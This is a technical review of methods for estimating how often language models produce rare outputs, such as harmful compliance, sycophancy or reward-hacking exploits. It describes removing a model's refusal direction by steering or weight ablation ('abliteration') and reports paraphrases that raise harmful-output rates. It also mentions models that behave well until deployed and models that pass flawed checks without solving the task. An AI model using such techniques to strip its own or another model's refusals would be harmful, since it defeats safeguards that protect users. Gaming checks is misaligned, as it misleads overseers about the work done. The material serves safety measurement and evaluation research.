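With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, the same as the number of real inputs used to find the true probabilities. The method doesn't have to check each vector, because for a given b, t has the highest logit when a satisfies a set of linear inequalities. After sorting the a values, the method can almost immediately count the ones that qualify.

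The step from n to n² is valid only if a and b are independent. Whitening only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Suppose a competing token's logit rises whenever a is extreme in either direction. a and b can still be uncorrelated, but the target is rarely the top token on real inputs because the competitor's logit rises along with its own. QLD would pair extreme values of a with ordinary values of b, and the estimate would be too high.

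### Importance sampling won, but ARC wanted the alternative

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If R is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

R − ln R − 1

An estimate that is ten times too low costs 6.7, and one that is ten times too high costs 1.4. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest best guess gives the lowest expected loss. (A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post about the study, has the ratio upside down, which would not be proper.)

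The estimators often returned zero, which has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton passed each estimate x through a fitted curve, a·x^c + b, before scoring it. The curve turns a zero into b. It also corrects an estimator that is always 100 times too high, so that estimator is not penalized. The scores therefore measure how informative an estimate is after calibration against known answers, which nobody has for a real rare event.

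On this measure, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD barely beat the best constant guess, which scores about the same as direct sampling would. Of the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS did better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to larger models being further from linear and depending more on interactions between tokens.

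ARC still prefers extrapolation, for two reasons. The first is that the triggering inputs may be impossible to find. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a 256-bit string designed to be infeasible to reverse, so importance sampling could not find an input that gives a particular hash. But if we treat the hash as random, we can estimate the probability of that output at about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

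The second reason concerns training. Using importance sampling to make a bad output rarer amounts to finding inputs that produce it and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. In their conference slides, Wu and Hilton call extrapolation "non-constructive" because it doesn't need examples of such inputs. It might therefore reduce a risk that adversarial training misses, such as a model that behaves well until it sees signs that it has been deployed.

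ARC has since moved to simpler networks. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a turn in its 2025 research towards outperforming random sampling as a way to understand what networks output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for plain feed-forward networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method, cumulant propagation, passes an approximate description of the distribution from layer to layer without running the network on any input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports much better estimates than sampling for wide networks and includes a demonstration on low probabilities. But the guarantee holds on average over random weights as the width grows, so it does not cover trained language models, whose weights are not random.

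### Scoring the raw estimates

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test without the fitted curve, and the ranking changed. They criticise both families of estimators. The importance samplers search through discrete text, often find no input that produces the rarest tokens, and then return zero. These samplers also need the exact probability of each input. QLD avoids zeros but assumes an independence that real activations lack, and in practice it overestimates the probabilities of the rarest tokens.

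Their replacement for the old loss is the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, it is

B(P | P̂) = ∫ (t − P) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = P to t = P̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes an underestimate relative to an equally large overestimate. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes the two errors equally. Parulekar and Liu multiply each token's loss by P^(α−2) so that the same relative error counts about equally however rare the token is. An optional extra factor, P^(−γ), gives the rarest tokens more weight.

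They also propose a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. Here it operates on activation vectors instead of text:

1. Record activations on 65,536 random inputs, whiten them, and fit a heavy-tailed distribution (a Student-t with five degrees of freedom) to each coordinate separately.
2. Start with 2,000 of the recorded vectors. Score each by the target's logit minus the highest competing logit.
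3. Set a threshold that about 40% of the vectors pass. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move every vector at random for 900 steps, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold, so that the copies spread out.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the score reaches zero, and multiply the shares that survived.

At 40% per level, a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 levels. The random moves follow the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. From a vector u, it proposes

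u′ = u + h·∇ln π(u) + √(2h)·ξ

where h is the step size, π is the fitted distribution and ξ is random noise. The gradient pulls the vector towards typical activations, while the rising thresholds push it towards the target. An acceptance test corrects for the finite step size.

The table gives the average SPB loss over the eight distributions, where lower is better.

| Layers | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
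|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS does best when overestimates and underestimates count equally, although the result for two layers is nearly a tie. QLD does best when underestimates count for more, because its errors are mostly overestimates. Both methods beat the importance samplers by a wide margin, the reverse of what Wu and Hilton found. The missing calibration probably explains much of this reversal, since the importance samplers are now penalized for estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu also improved QLD's results by fixing a bug in the public QLD code, in the routine that finds the shortest vector.

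None of the estimators is accurate in absolute terms. For α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, an estimate that is off by a factor of m in either direction has a loss of 2(√m + 1/√m − 2). The best average loss for α = 1.5 is 17, which is what an estimator would get if every estimate were off by a factor of about 110. A minority of very bad estimates may account for much of that average. The loss for an estimate of zero also depends on ε. With the ε used for the upper half of the table, that loss is about 30 for a token with a probability of 1 in a billion and about 3,400 for one at 1 in 100,000. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, GA-AMLS kept its lead for the models with one and four layers.

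The errors are also hard to detect by rerunning the methods. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times each for 264 tokens. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error (on a log scale), so five runs would usually give nearly the same wrong answer. For GA-AMLS, the likely cause of the errors is the fitted distribution. On hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model, 11 of 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, compared with 1 of 12 with the default Student-t.

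Even the true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears about four times in 2³² inputs, which gives a relative error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5, especially on the two-layer model. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD.

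### From random inputs to reasoning traces

The problem carries over to reasoning models if the trace replaces the random input. The prompt c stays fixed, the model draws a trace r with probability p(r | c), and the answer is the output. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also fixes the input, to isolate the problem of finding rare output trajectories. If the model samples its answer instead of taking the top token, s(r) replaces the yes-or-no event.

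The distribution changes. A trace has thousands of tokens that depend on each other, and the model itself defines their probabilities. No experiment described above tests the estimators under these conditions, so what follows is inference.

**ITGIS** does not carry over to reasoning traces because, as the Alignment Research Center notes, its definition requires independent tokens. One could apply a similar adjustment to each next-token distribution and still compute exact weights, but the scores would mean little. They are averages by position, and position 3,000 may be in the middle of a formula in one trace and in a closing remark in another. The gradient also measures the effect of swapping one token while the rest stay the same, but a model that had written a different token would have continued differently. Small, poorly aimed changes at thousands of tokens would make the importance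 weights useless.

The target distribution of **MHIS**, p(r | c) · exp(M_t(c, r)/T), makes sense for traces because the target model can score any trace. If ln s(r) replaces the logit and T = 1, it is the trace posterior. But the random walk MHIS uses to sample from this distribution does not work for traces. When tokens are independent, changing one has no effect on the probabilities of the others, but in a trace it can change the probability of every later token. Suppose a trace derives "7" and repeats it five times. If the walk changes the first 7 to a 6, and each later 7 now has a probability of 1% instead of nearly 1, the edited trace is about 10 billion times less probable, and the walk will almost certainly reject it. A usable move also has to rewrite the text after the edit. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) runs chains of this kind over whole completions.

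A working walk would also not give the probability P directly, because its traces follow the posterior and P is the posterior's normalising constant. In principle, one can recover P from the same traces, since the average of 1/s(r) under the posterior is 1/P, but the estimate can be far off. Suppose one trace in 100,000 makes a* certain and the others give it a probability of one in a trillion. Nearly every trace from the posterior then has s(r) = 1, and the estimate of P is 1 instead of 0.00001. The traces that would correct it make up only one in 10 million of the posterior. A series of walks at intermediate temperatures can fix this, but running them all takes more computation.

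GLD and QLD can be used almost unchanged, since they need only a sample of activations from the point where the answer begins. The Alignment Research Center says that both could be applied in their current form to inputs written by a generative model. They don't need trace probabilities, so dependence between tokens and trace length don't affect the formulas. The same sample of traces also works for every candidate answer to a prompt. The smaller obstacles are that the answer has to be identifiable from a single token, and that QLD can't use its counting shortcut if the model samples that token.

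These estimates may be poor when a trace ends by stating its result, because the activations before the answer then probably form separate clusters, one for each result. If the model nearly always concludes 7 or 8, recombining parts of those activations reveals little about how often it makes the slip that leads to 6. Two models could produce identical activations in every sampled trace and still differ a thousandfold in how often they make that slip. Extrapolation is more plausible when the rare answer is the extreme end of something that varies gradually, such as how inclined a model is to refuse a request by the end of its trace.

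**GA-AMLS** has the same strengths and the same weakness. It can move an activation smoothly from the "7" cluster to the region that gives "6", but the probability it assigns to that path comes from the fitted distribution, not from how often arithmetic slips occur. Parulekar and Liu add that the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real text. However, splitting does not depend on activations and also works on partial traces.

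The procedure for checking the answers doesn't scale either. Drawing 2³² traces of 10,000 tokens would take 43 trillion tokens for a single prompt. Parulekar and Liu tuned their method on tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which direct sampling can measure with modest compute in their setting. For reasoning models, direct sampling is practical only at the upper end of that range.

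## Steered models as proposals: Angell and colleagues, 2026

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still comply once in several thousand attempts. In a paper at ICML 2026, Angell and colleagues estimate how often this happens by sampling from a steered copy of the model, which refuses less, and reweighting its outputs. Their target models answer without reasoning first, so the whole output x takes the place of the trace. The rare answer is any output that a language model judge marks as harmful.

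They first measured how common such outputs are. They used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without any tricks for getting around refusals. For each request, they generated one output with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and 10,000 outputs at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful output.

| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
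|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful outputs for fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but for more after about 1,000 samples per request.

### How steering makes a proposal

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an activation. To build a steering vector, researchers run the model on examples with and without some property, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that roughly corresponds to the property. Shifting the activations along this direction while the model writes makes the property more or less likely to appear in the output.

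For refusals, Angell and colleagues used 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. They recorded the activations just before the model starts its response, which gave them one candidate direction for each layer and token position. They tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind. Removing a good direction makes the model comply with harmful requests but barely changes its output on harmless ones, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

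The steered model removes part of this direction from every activation:

v′ = v − λ · (d · v) · d

Here v is the activation, d is the refusal direction (scaled to length 1), and λ is the steering strength. Setting λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and λ = 1 removes the direction entirely. The researchers often used a value below 1.

Building this vector requires harmful requests but no harmful outputs, which helps when harmful outputs are rare. For sycophancy and hallucination, the researchers needed example responses. They used system prompts to make the model show or avoid the trait, kept the responses that a judge confirmed, and computed the vector from those. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* lists this need for examples as a reason not to use the method on much rarer events. Even for refusals, tuning the proposal later requires some harmful outputs from steered models.

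### Strength, mixing share and switch point

Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs, but they resemble the target model's own harmful outputs less. A formula in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates the two effects:

relative variance = (1/n) · [(1 − h)/h + χ²/h]

Here h is the proposal's hit rate, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the target model's harmful outputs and the proposal's. Suppose P is 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling has a χ² of zero but a tiny h, and needs about a million outputs for a 10% relative error. A steered model with h = 0.5 and χ² = 20 needs about 4,100. If stronger steering raises h to 0.9 but χ² to 2,000, the number goes back up to about 222,000. (These values are illustrations.)

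Angell and colleagues add two settings that bring the proposal closer to the target model. The mixing share α is the target model's share in the per-token mixing described earlier. The switch point t is the number of tokens the steered model produces before the target model produces the rest. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under the proposal and the target model, so they cancel in the importance weight.

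To choose the three settings, the researchers use the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation. The aim is to minimise KL(q* || q), using weighted samples from other proposals in place of samples from the ideal one:

1. Define a grid of possible settings. For each sample, pick a setting φ from the grid at random and generate an output with it.
2. Have the judge mark each output, with J(x) = 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise, and compute its importance weight w(x).
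3. Score every setting on the grid with the formula below, and keep the one with the lowest score.

L(φ) = −(1/k) · Σ w(x_i) · J(x_i) · ln q_φ(x_i)

A setting scores well if it gives high probability to the harmful outputs that the target model is most likely to write. The same k samples can be used to score every setting, because scoring takes only a pass over existing text.

The researchers ran this search on 10% of the requests and used the best-scoring setting for every request. This may favour the easier requests. For a single request, the formula can leave out 1/P because it is the same for every setting. But P differs between requests, so if the scores are added up without correction, a request with a P of 10% counts about 1,000 times as much as one with a P of 1 in 10,000. Dividing each request's score by an estimate of its P would correct this, but the estimate would be poor for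 the rarest events.

In all five models, the selected proposal had a lower mean squared error than proposals with other steering strengths. That comparison also gives most weight to more common events, which have the largest absolute errors. The paper does not report the selected settings or the length of the outputs, so it is unclear how much the switch contributed.

### The savings

For each request, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs from the selected proposal and compared the weighted estimate with a reference value, the share of harmful outputs among 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates were close to the reference, and they approached it with fewer outputs than direct sampling needed. In another comparison, 500 weighted samples gave a nonzero estimate for more requests than 1,000 direct samples did.

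The second test covered sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used 20 leading but harmless questions per trait, such as a request to describe the mating habits of the fictional Pacific Tree Octopus. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a response counted only if it reached 50 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

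Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. These factors follow from the design, which compares 1,000 or 500 weighted samples with 10,000 direct ones. The reduction in compute is smaller, because the target model has to score every output the steered model generates, and choosing the settings also takes samples.

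### How much the reference runs can confirm

A reference run of 10,000 outputs is too small to test estimates near 1 in 10,000. At that probability, the run produces one harmful output on average, and observing exactly one gives a 95% confidence interval for the probability of about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. A weighted estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or far more accurate than the reference, and comparing the two would not reveal which. Checking the estimate to within 10% would take about a million direct samples per request.

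There is almost no check on probabilities below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out every request whose reference estimate was zero. According to the counts in the table above, this removes about 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. So for the models that refuse most reliably, the comparison covers mainly the requests they are most likely to comply with.

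Leaving out the zeros can bias the comparison in either direction. It hides any overestimate on a request that produced no harmful output in 10,000 tries, but it can also make a good estimator look bad. If the true P is 1 in 100,000, the reference run has about a 10% chance of containing a hit. When it does, the request stays in the comparison with a reference value of at least 1 in 10,000, and a perfect estimate appears to be at least ten times too low.

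The researchers also raised any estimate below one in a million to that value. With 1,000 samples, direct sampling misses a 1-in-10,000 event about 90% of the time, and each miss then counts as an estimate 100 times too low. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, each miss would count as only ten times too low. Part of the measured advantage over direct sampling on a log scale may therefore depend on the arbitrary choice of floor.

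The same judge defines the event in both the weighted and the reference runs, so their agreement can't show whether the judge is right. For the StrongREJECT requests, the judge was a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter Gemma model that scored outputs on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged output in 10,000 samples even if no output was harmful. The Olmo result suggests that the judge does better than this, at least on Olmo's outputs. Only 17.9% of requests had a flagged output, so if false alarms are equally likely on every request, they occur in at most about 1 in 50,000 outputs. Even that rate would be too high for estimating a P of one in a million.

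Weighting also changes how these mistakes affect the estimate. If a steered model refuses half the time, a typical refusal has a weight of about 2. One wrongly flagged refusal among 1,000 samples then adds about 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true value if P is 1 in 10,000. It would be worth having a person read the few outputs that contribute most to each estimate.

### An independent test on short outputs

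Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compared steering and other proposals with exact samples of rare behaviours. They generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, with reasoning switched off and a limit of 50 tokens. They looked for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as a profane word or a Chinese character, so the results didn't depend on a judge's accuracy. From these they built 21 tasks with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

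No method both used little compute and came close to the true distribution. Steering and prompting stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, while their KL divergence was still high. In one comparison, the steered model's divergence from the genuine hits reached 50 nats, the highest value the benchmark records. The budget for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is 11.5 nats.

The steered outputs may have been natural despite that score. A proposal that shows the behaviour in fewer than 10% of its outputs is given the score of a dummy that always returns the same response, which would also be close to 50. Xun and colleagues report that whether steering failed depended more on which behaviour was targeted than on how rare it was. Refusal may be an unusually favourable case, because researchers already knew that a single direction largely controls it.

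Their results on the other parts of the method are mixed. Blending in the original model for some initial tokens and then letting it finish the response, as Angell and colleagues do, greatly reduced the divergence where it was high. But for choosing among candidate proposals, a score that estimates the reverse divergence, from the proposal's hits to the genuine ones, worked better than the cross-entropy score. One plausible reason is that a few hits with very large weights can dominate the cross-entropy score.

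### Paraphrases and unseen queries

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to study how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 non-adversarial paraphrases of each request (it refused for four of the 313). The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the most harmful paraphrase.

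The low end of such comparisons is doubtful. For another request, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², based on at most 1,000 samples. A value like this means that every harmful output in the sample was extremely improbable under the target model. The model may have a much likelier way of complying that the steered model did not produce. The high end is easy to check by direct sampling, and the researchers did so for 100 requests, with 100 outputs each:

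| Model | Original wording drew a harmful output | Most harmful paraphrase did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Paraphrasing the prompt therefore changes P, though by an uncertain amount. An estimate of P applies only to the exact prompt used, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that P is low for another.

For this reason, the researchers also estimate the risk across many queries. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation queries whose probability of a harmful output is at most τ. If n new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of them exceeds τ is

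1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1% of the evaluation queries have a probability above 1 in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too.

They tested the formula on the 7,725 paraphrases, using a random 30% to predict the risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was an easy test, because if they split the paraphrases individually, almost every original request had paraphrases in both groups, and the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the 30%. The formula also can't extrapolate, because it predicts zero risk for any τ above the highest estimate in the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues handle that case by fitting a curve to the largest values. They had to use the probability of fixed, hand-written harmful outputs in place of P, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates of P instead.

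### The extension to reasoning models

Angell and colleagues limited their experiments to models without reasoning because of compute, but they give a formula for reasoning models. The steered model writes a trace r and an answer a, and the judge sees only the answer:

P = average of [p(r, a | c) / q(r, a | c)] · J(a), over pairs (r, a) from q

They also propose a version for conversations, in which another model plays the user. The weight is the product of the ratios for the target model's turns. The simulated user's probabilities cancel because the same simulator talks to both the steered and the original model. The estimate would apply to conversations with that simulator, and every turn would add tokens to the weight.

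No published study appears to have tested the reasoning formula with a steered model. The formula is correct, but its weight covers the entire trace, so small mismatches between the steered and original models add up. An experiment in *Iterative Unalignment* gives some reason to worry even about much shorter outputs. It used the cross-entropy method to find steering vectors for events in which GPT-2 writes a particular token. The resulting proposals needed fewer samples than direct sampling in some cases with 10-token outputs, but they were no better with 50-token outputs and probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Angell and colleagues compute their vectors from examples instead, so their proposals might work better.

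Switching matters most here, since it is the only one of the three settings that takes tokens out of the weight altogether. If the steered model writes the first t tokens and the target model writes everything else, including the answer, the total divergence is

KL(q* || q_switch) = (mismatch over the first t tokens) + (average of ln(1/V_t))

V_t is the prefix value at the switch, the probability that the target model goes on to give the rare answer. The average is over traces from the trace posterior. The second term arises because the target model has to reach the rare answer by chance after the switch.

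The earlier proposal, which is off by 0.002 nats per token, needs about 485 million samples on a 10,000-token trace. The table shows what happens if it stops after 500 tokens, with a mismatch of 1 nat, when P is 1 in 100,000. The figures are for the case where every trace in the posterior has the same prefix value.

| Prefix value at the switch | ln(1/V), in nats | Samples needed, by the KL rule |
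|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | about 5 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | about 27 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | about 270 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | about 27,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | about 270,000 |

In the last row, the first 500 tokens make no difference to the answer, so steering them only adds noise. The savings in the other rows are large, but they require traces that lead to the rare answer to differ from ordinary ones by token 500. Other methods try to reduce the computation still needed after the switch. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes a way to shift effort towards promising partial outputs without a steered model.

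While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. After the switch, the target model must discard the steered model's stored results and process the prefix again. Otherwise the steering continues to influence the later tokens, so their probabilities no longer cancel in the weight, which can make the weight wrong.

### Where in the trace to steer

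The prefix value starts at P and, on a trace that produces the rare answer, ends near 1. The ideal proposal changes the probability of each next token by the factor

(prefix value after the token) / (prefix value before it)

Steering therefore helps only at tokens that change the prefix value. When a model refuses without reasoning, these tokens are probably near the start. Angell and colleagues print a Llama-3.1-8B refusal to explain how to make a fake ID that begins "I can't provide information", and a harmful response from the same model that begins "I can provide you with general information". Steering the first few tokens may be enough in such cases.

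In a reasoning trace, the decisive step can come much later. An arithmetic slip might occur at token 4,000, and a model might deliberate for a page before it decides to comply. It would then make more sense to let the target model write the beginning, steer only a short window from token s to token t, and switch back. The divergence has three parts:

average of ln(V_s/P) + (mismatch within the window) + average of ln(1/V_t)

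The first term is zero if nothing before the window affects the answer. The window can also start at a particular kind of sentence, such as one about whether to refuse, instead of at a fixed position. The weights remain exact as long as the rule for starting the window depends only on text already written.

Several studies suggest that steering can act on particular parts of a trace. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports vectors that increase or decrease backtracking and expressions of uncertainty in two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), researchers computed a backtracking vector from selected positions within traces. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), steering the activations at a single reasoning step could determine whether the model used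 that step, and so change its answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports steering that makes reasoning models safer on outputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and steering in the opposite direction might give a proposal that favours unsafe outputs. These studies aimed to control or explain behaviour, so they don't show how large the importance weights would be.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran the closest existing test of the reasoning extension. It studied reward hacking, in which a model passes a flawed automatic check without properly solving the task. The target was GPT-OSS-20b at several stages of fine-tuning on such exploits. The proposal was a second copy that was fine-tuned on exploits without reasoning. This copy wrote the first words of a reasoning trace, the target continued it, and the weight was computed from the opening words alone. This is the same method as switching, except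 that the proposal is a fine-tuned model instead of a steered one.

| Checkpoint | Weighted estimate | Direct sampling | Estimate / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0045 | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 3.9 |

The early estimates are up to 100,000 times too low. The direct figure at checkpoint 1 is based on only two exploits, but sampling error can't explain a gap of that size. A probability can't exceed 1, so the estimate of 1.4 at checkpoint 76 shows how noisy the weights were.

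EleutherAI traced the underestimates to the proposal, which hardly ever produced the openings that led to most early exploits. The fine-tuned copy tended to start reasoning about exploits at once, often within four words, whereas most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. Of the 56 exploits that direct sampling found at checkpoint 15, 35 had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in the reasoning. In the other 21, the first such word appeared a median of 74% of the way through.

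Longer prefixes didn't solve the problem. At checkpoint 1, extending the prefix from 5 words to 100 raised the exploit rate from 4.1% to 18.6%, which reduces ln(1/V) by only about 1.5 nats. If those rates are typical, the extension helps only if the 95 extra words add less than 1.5 nats of mismatch, or 0.016 nats per word. EleutherAI also tried prefixes from a fine-tuned Qwen model, which usually didn't mention exploits until at least halfway through its reasoning. Its prefixes often needed more than 1,000 words to have any effect, and the weights then varied enormously.

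The estimates were better at showing trends. Across 16 combinations of model and exploit type, their slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that later became common from those that didn't. EleutherAI cautions that this was an easy task, because most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits.

A few dozen genuine rare outputs would show where in the trace to steer, but finding them by direct sampling takes the many model runs that importance sampling is meant to avoid. Xun and colleagues had the same problem with short outputs. Fine-tuning on genuine examples eventually gave them a closer match than steering or prompting did, but it took about a million model runs to equal those methods.

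## Extrapolating from a less safe variant: Pernice and Aranguri, 2026

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend the target model with a less safe variant, measure how often different blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the target model. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, does not use importance weights.

The target is Qwen 3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The variant is an "abliterated" copy, which means that someone has removed the refusal direction from its weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes the edit. Each matrix W that writes to the model's activations becomes

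W′ = W − d · dᵀ · W

where d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. No layer can then write anything along d, which has the same effect as steering with λ = 1 throughout. *WRDO* (2026) cautions that a single direction controls refusal only "to a first approximation", and that the usual recipe averages over requests as different as malware and disinformation. The variant may therefore comply more readily with some kinds of request than with others.

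### Blending and extrapolating

At each token, the two models' logits are combined:

logits_α = α · logits_original + (1 − α) · logits_variant

Setting α = 1 gives the target model and α = 0 gives the variant. The program draws a token from the blend, adds it to the text, runs both models on the longer text, and repeats. The per-token mixing described earlier averages probabilities, so a token has a fair chance of being drawn if either model gives it a high probability. Averaging logits instead multiplies powers of the probabilities, so a token needs a reasonable probability under both models to be drawn often.

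A simple case shows why the trend might be a straight line. Suppose there are only two first tokens, one leading to compliance and the other to refusal. The target complies once in 100,000 times and the variant nine times in ten. The log-odds of compliance then change linearly with α, from 2.2 at the variant to −11.5 at the target. At the midpoint they are −4.7, a compliance rate of about 1%. When the rate is small, its log nearly equals the log-odds, so the log-rate is nearly linear too. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly derives log-odds that are linear in steering strength, assuming concepts correspond to directions in activation space.

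On real prompts, Pernice and Aranguri found that the log-rate was approximately linear in α as long as the rate was not close to 1. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 outputs at each blend, until at least half of them comply.
2. Move back towards the target, drawing between 13 and 100 outputs at each blend, until none of them comply.
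3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the rates below 50%, and read off its value at α = 1.

If fewer than two blends produce any compliance, the prediction defaults to one in a million. This happened for fewer than 1 in 100 prompts.

With 100 outputs per blend, the lowest rate that can enter the fit is 1%. Predicting a rate of 1 in 100,000 means extending the line over another three orders of magnitude, so noise in the last few points can change the prediction a lot. In the two-token example, the fit would typically cover blends from α = 0.2 to 0.5. If the last blend produced two compliant outputs instead of one, the prediction would nearly triple. The stopping rule adds an upward bias, because a blend with a true rate of 0.3% either produces no compliant outputs and ends the fit, or enters the fit with a measured rate of at least 1%. Even without noise, the line would predict about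 2 in 100,000 instead of 1, because the log-rate curves slightly as the rate approaches 50%. Fitting the log-odds would remove this error in this example.

The method needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common. If fine-tuning introduced the behaviour, *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests a way to make one. Goodfire used the same arithmetic to go beyond the fine-tuned model, adding a multiple of the difference between the logits after and before fine-tuning. For a small Llama model trained on data with 5% bad medical advice, this raised the rate of harmful answers to an unrelated prompt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Goodfire presents amplification as a way to find rare behaviours, not to measure how common they are, but one could in principle estimate the fine-tuned model's rate by extrapolating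 from several amplified models.

### A test of ranking

Pernice and Aranguri used the 200 standard harmful prompts in HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, and generated 100,000 outputs per prompt from the target model at temperature 1. They used GPT-5.4-mini with StrongREJECT's refusal rubric to judge the outputs. The task was to take the prompts with no compliant answer in 100 outputs and separate those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 outputs from those with none.

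The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. With 100 outputs at every blend, extrapolation needed 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling to reach the same AUROC. Using 10 per blend for the search raised this factor to 28, and varying the number used for the fit raised it to up to 30. These factors are averages over 500 simulated runs.

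Generating 30 times fewer outputs of the same length takes only roughly 15 times less computation, because combining the logits of two models doubles the decoding time and memory, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the estimates. An estimator that returned √P instead of the true probability P would report 0.3% for a probability of 1 in 100,000, yet have the same AUROC as one that returned P exactly. The result shows that extrapolation is good at picking out the prompts where compliance is possible, but not how close the predicted probabilities are to the true ones.

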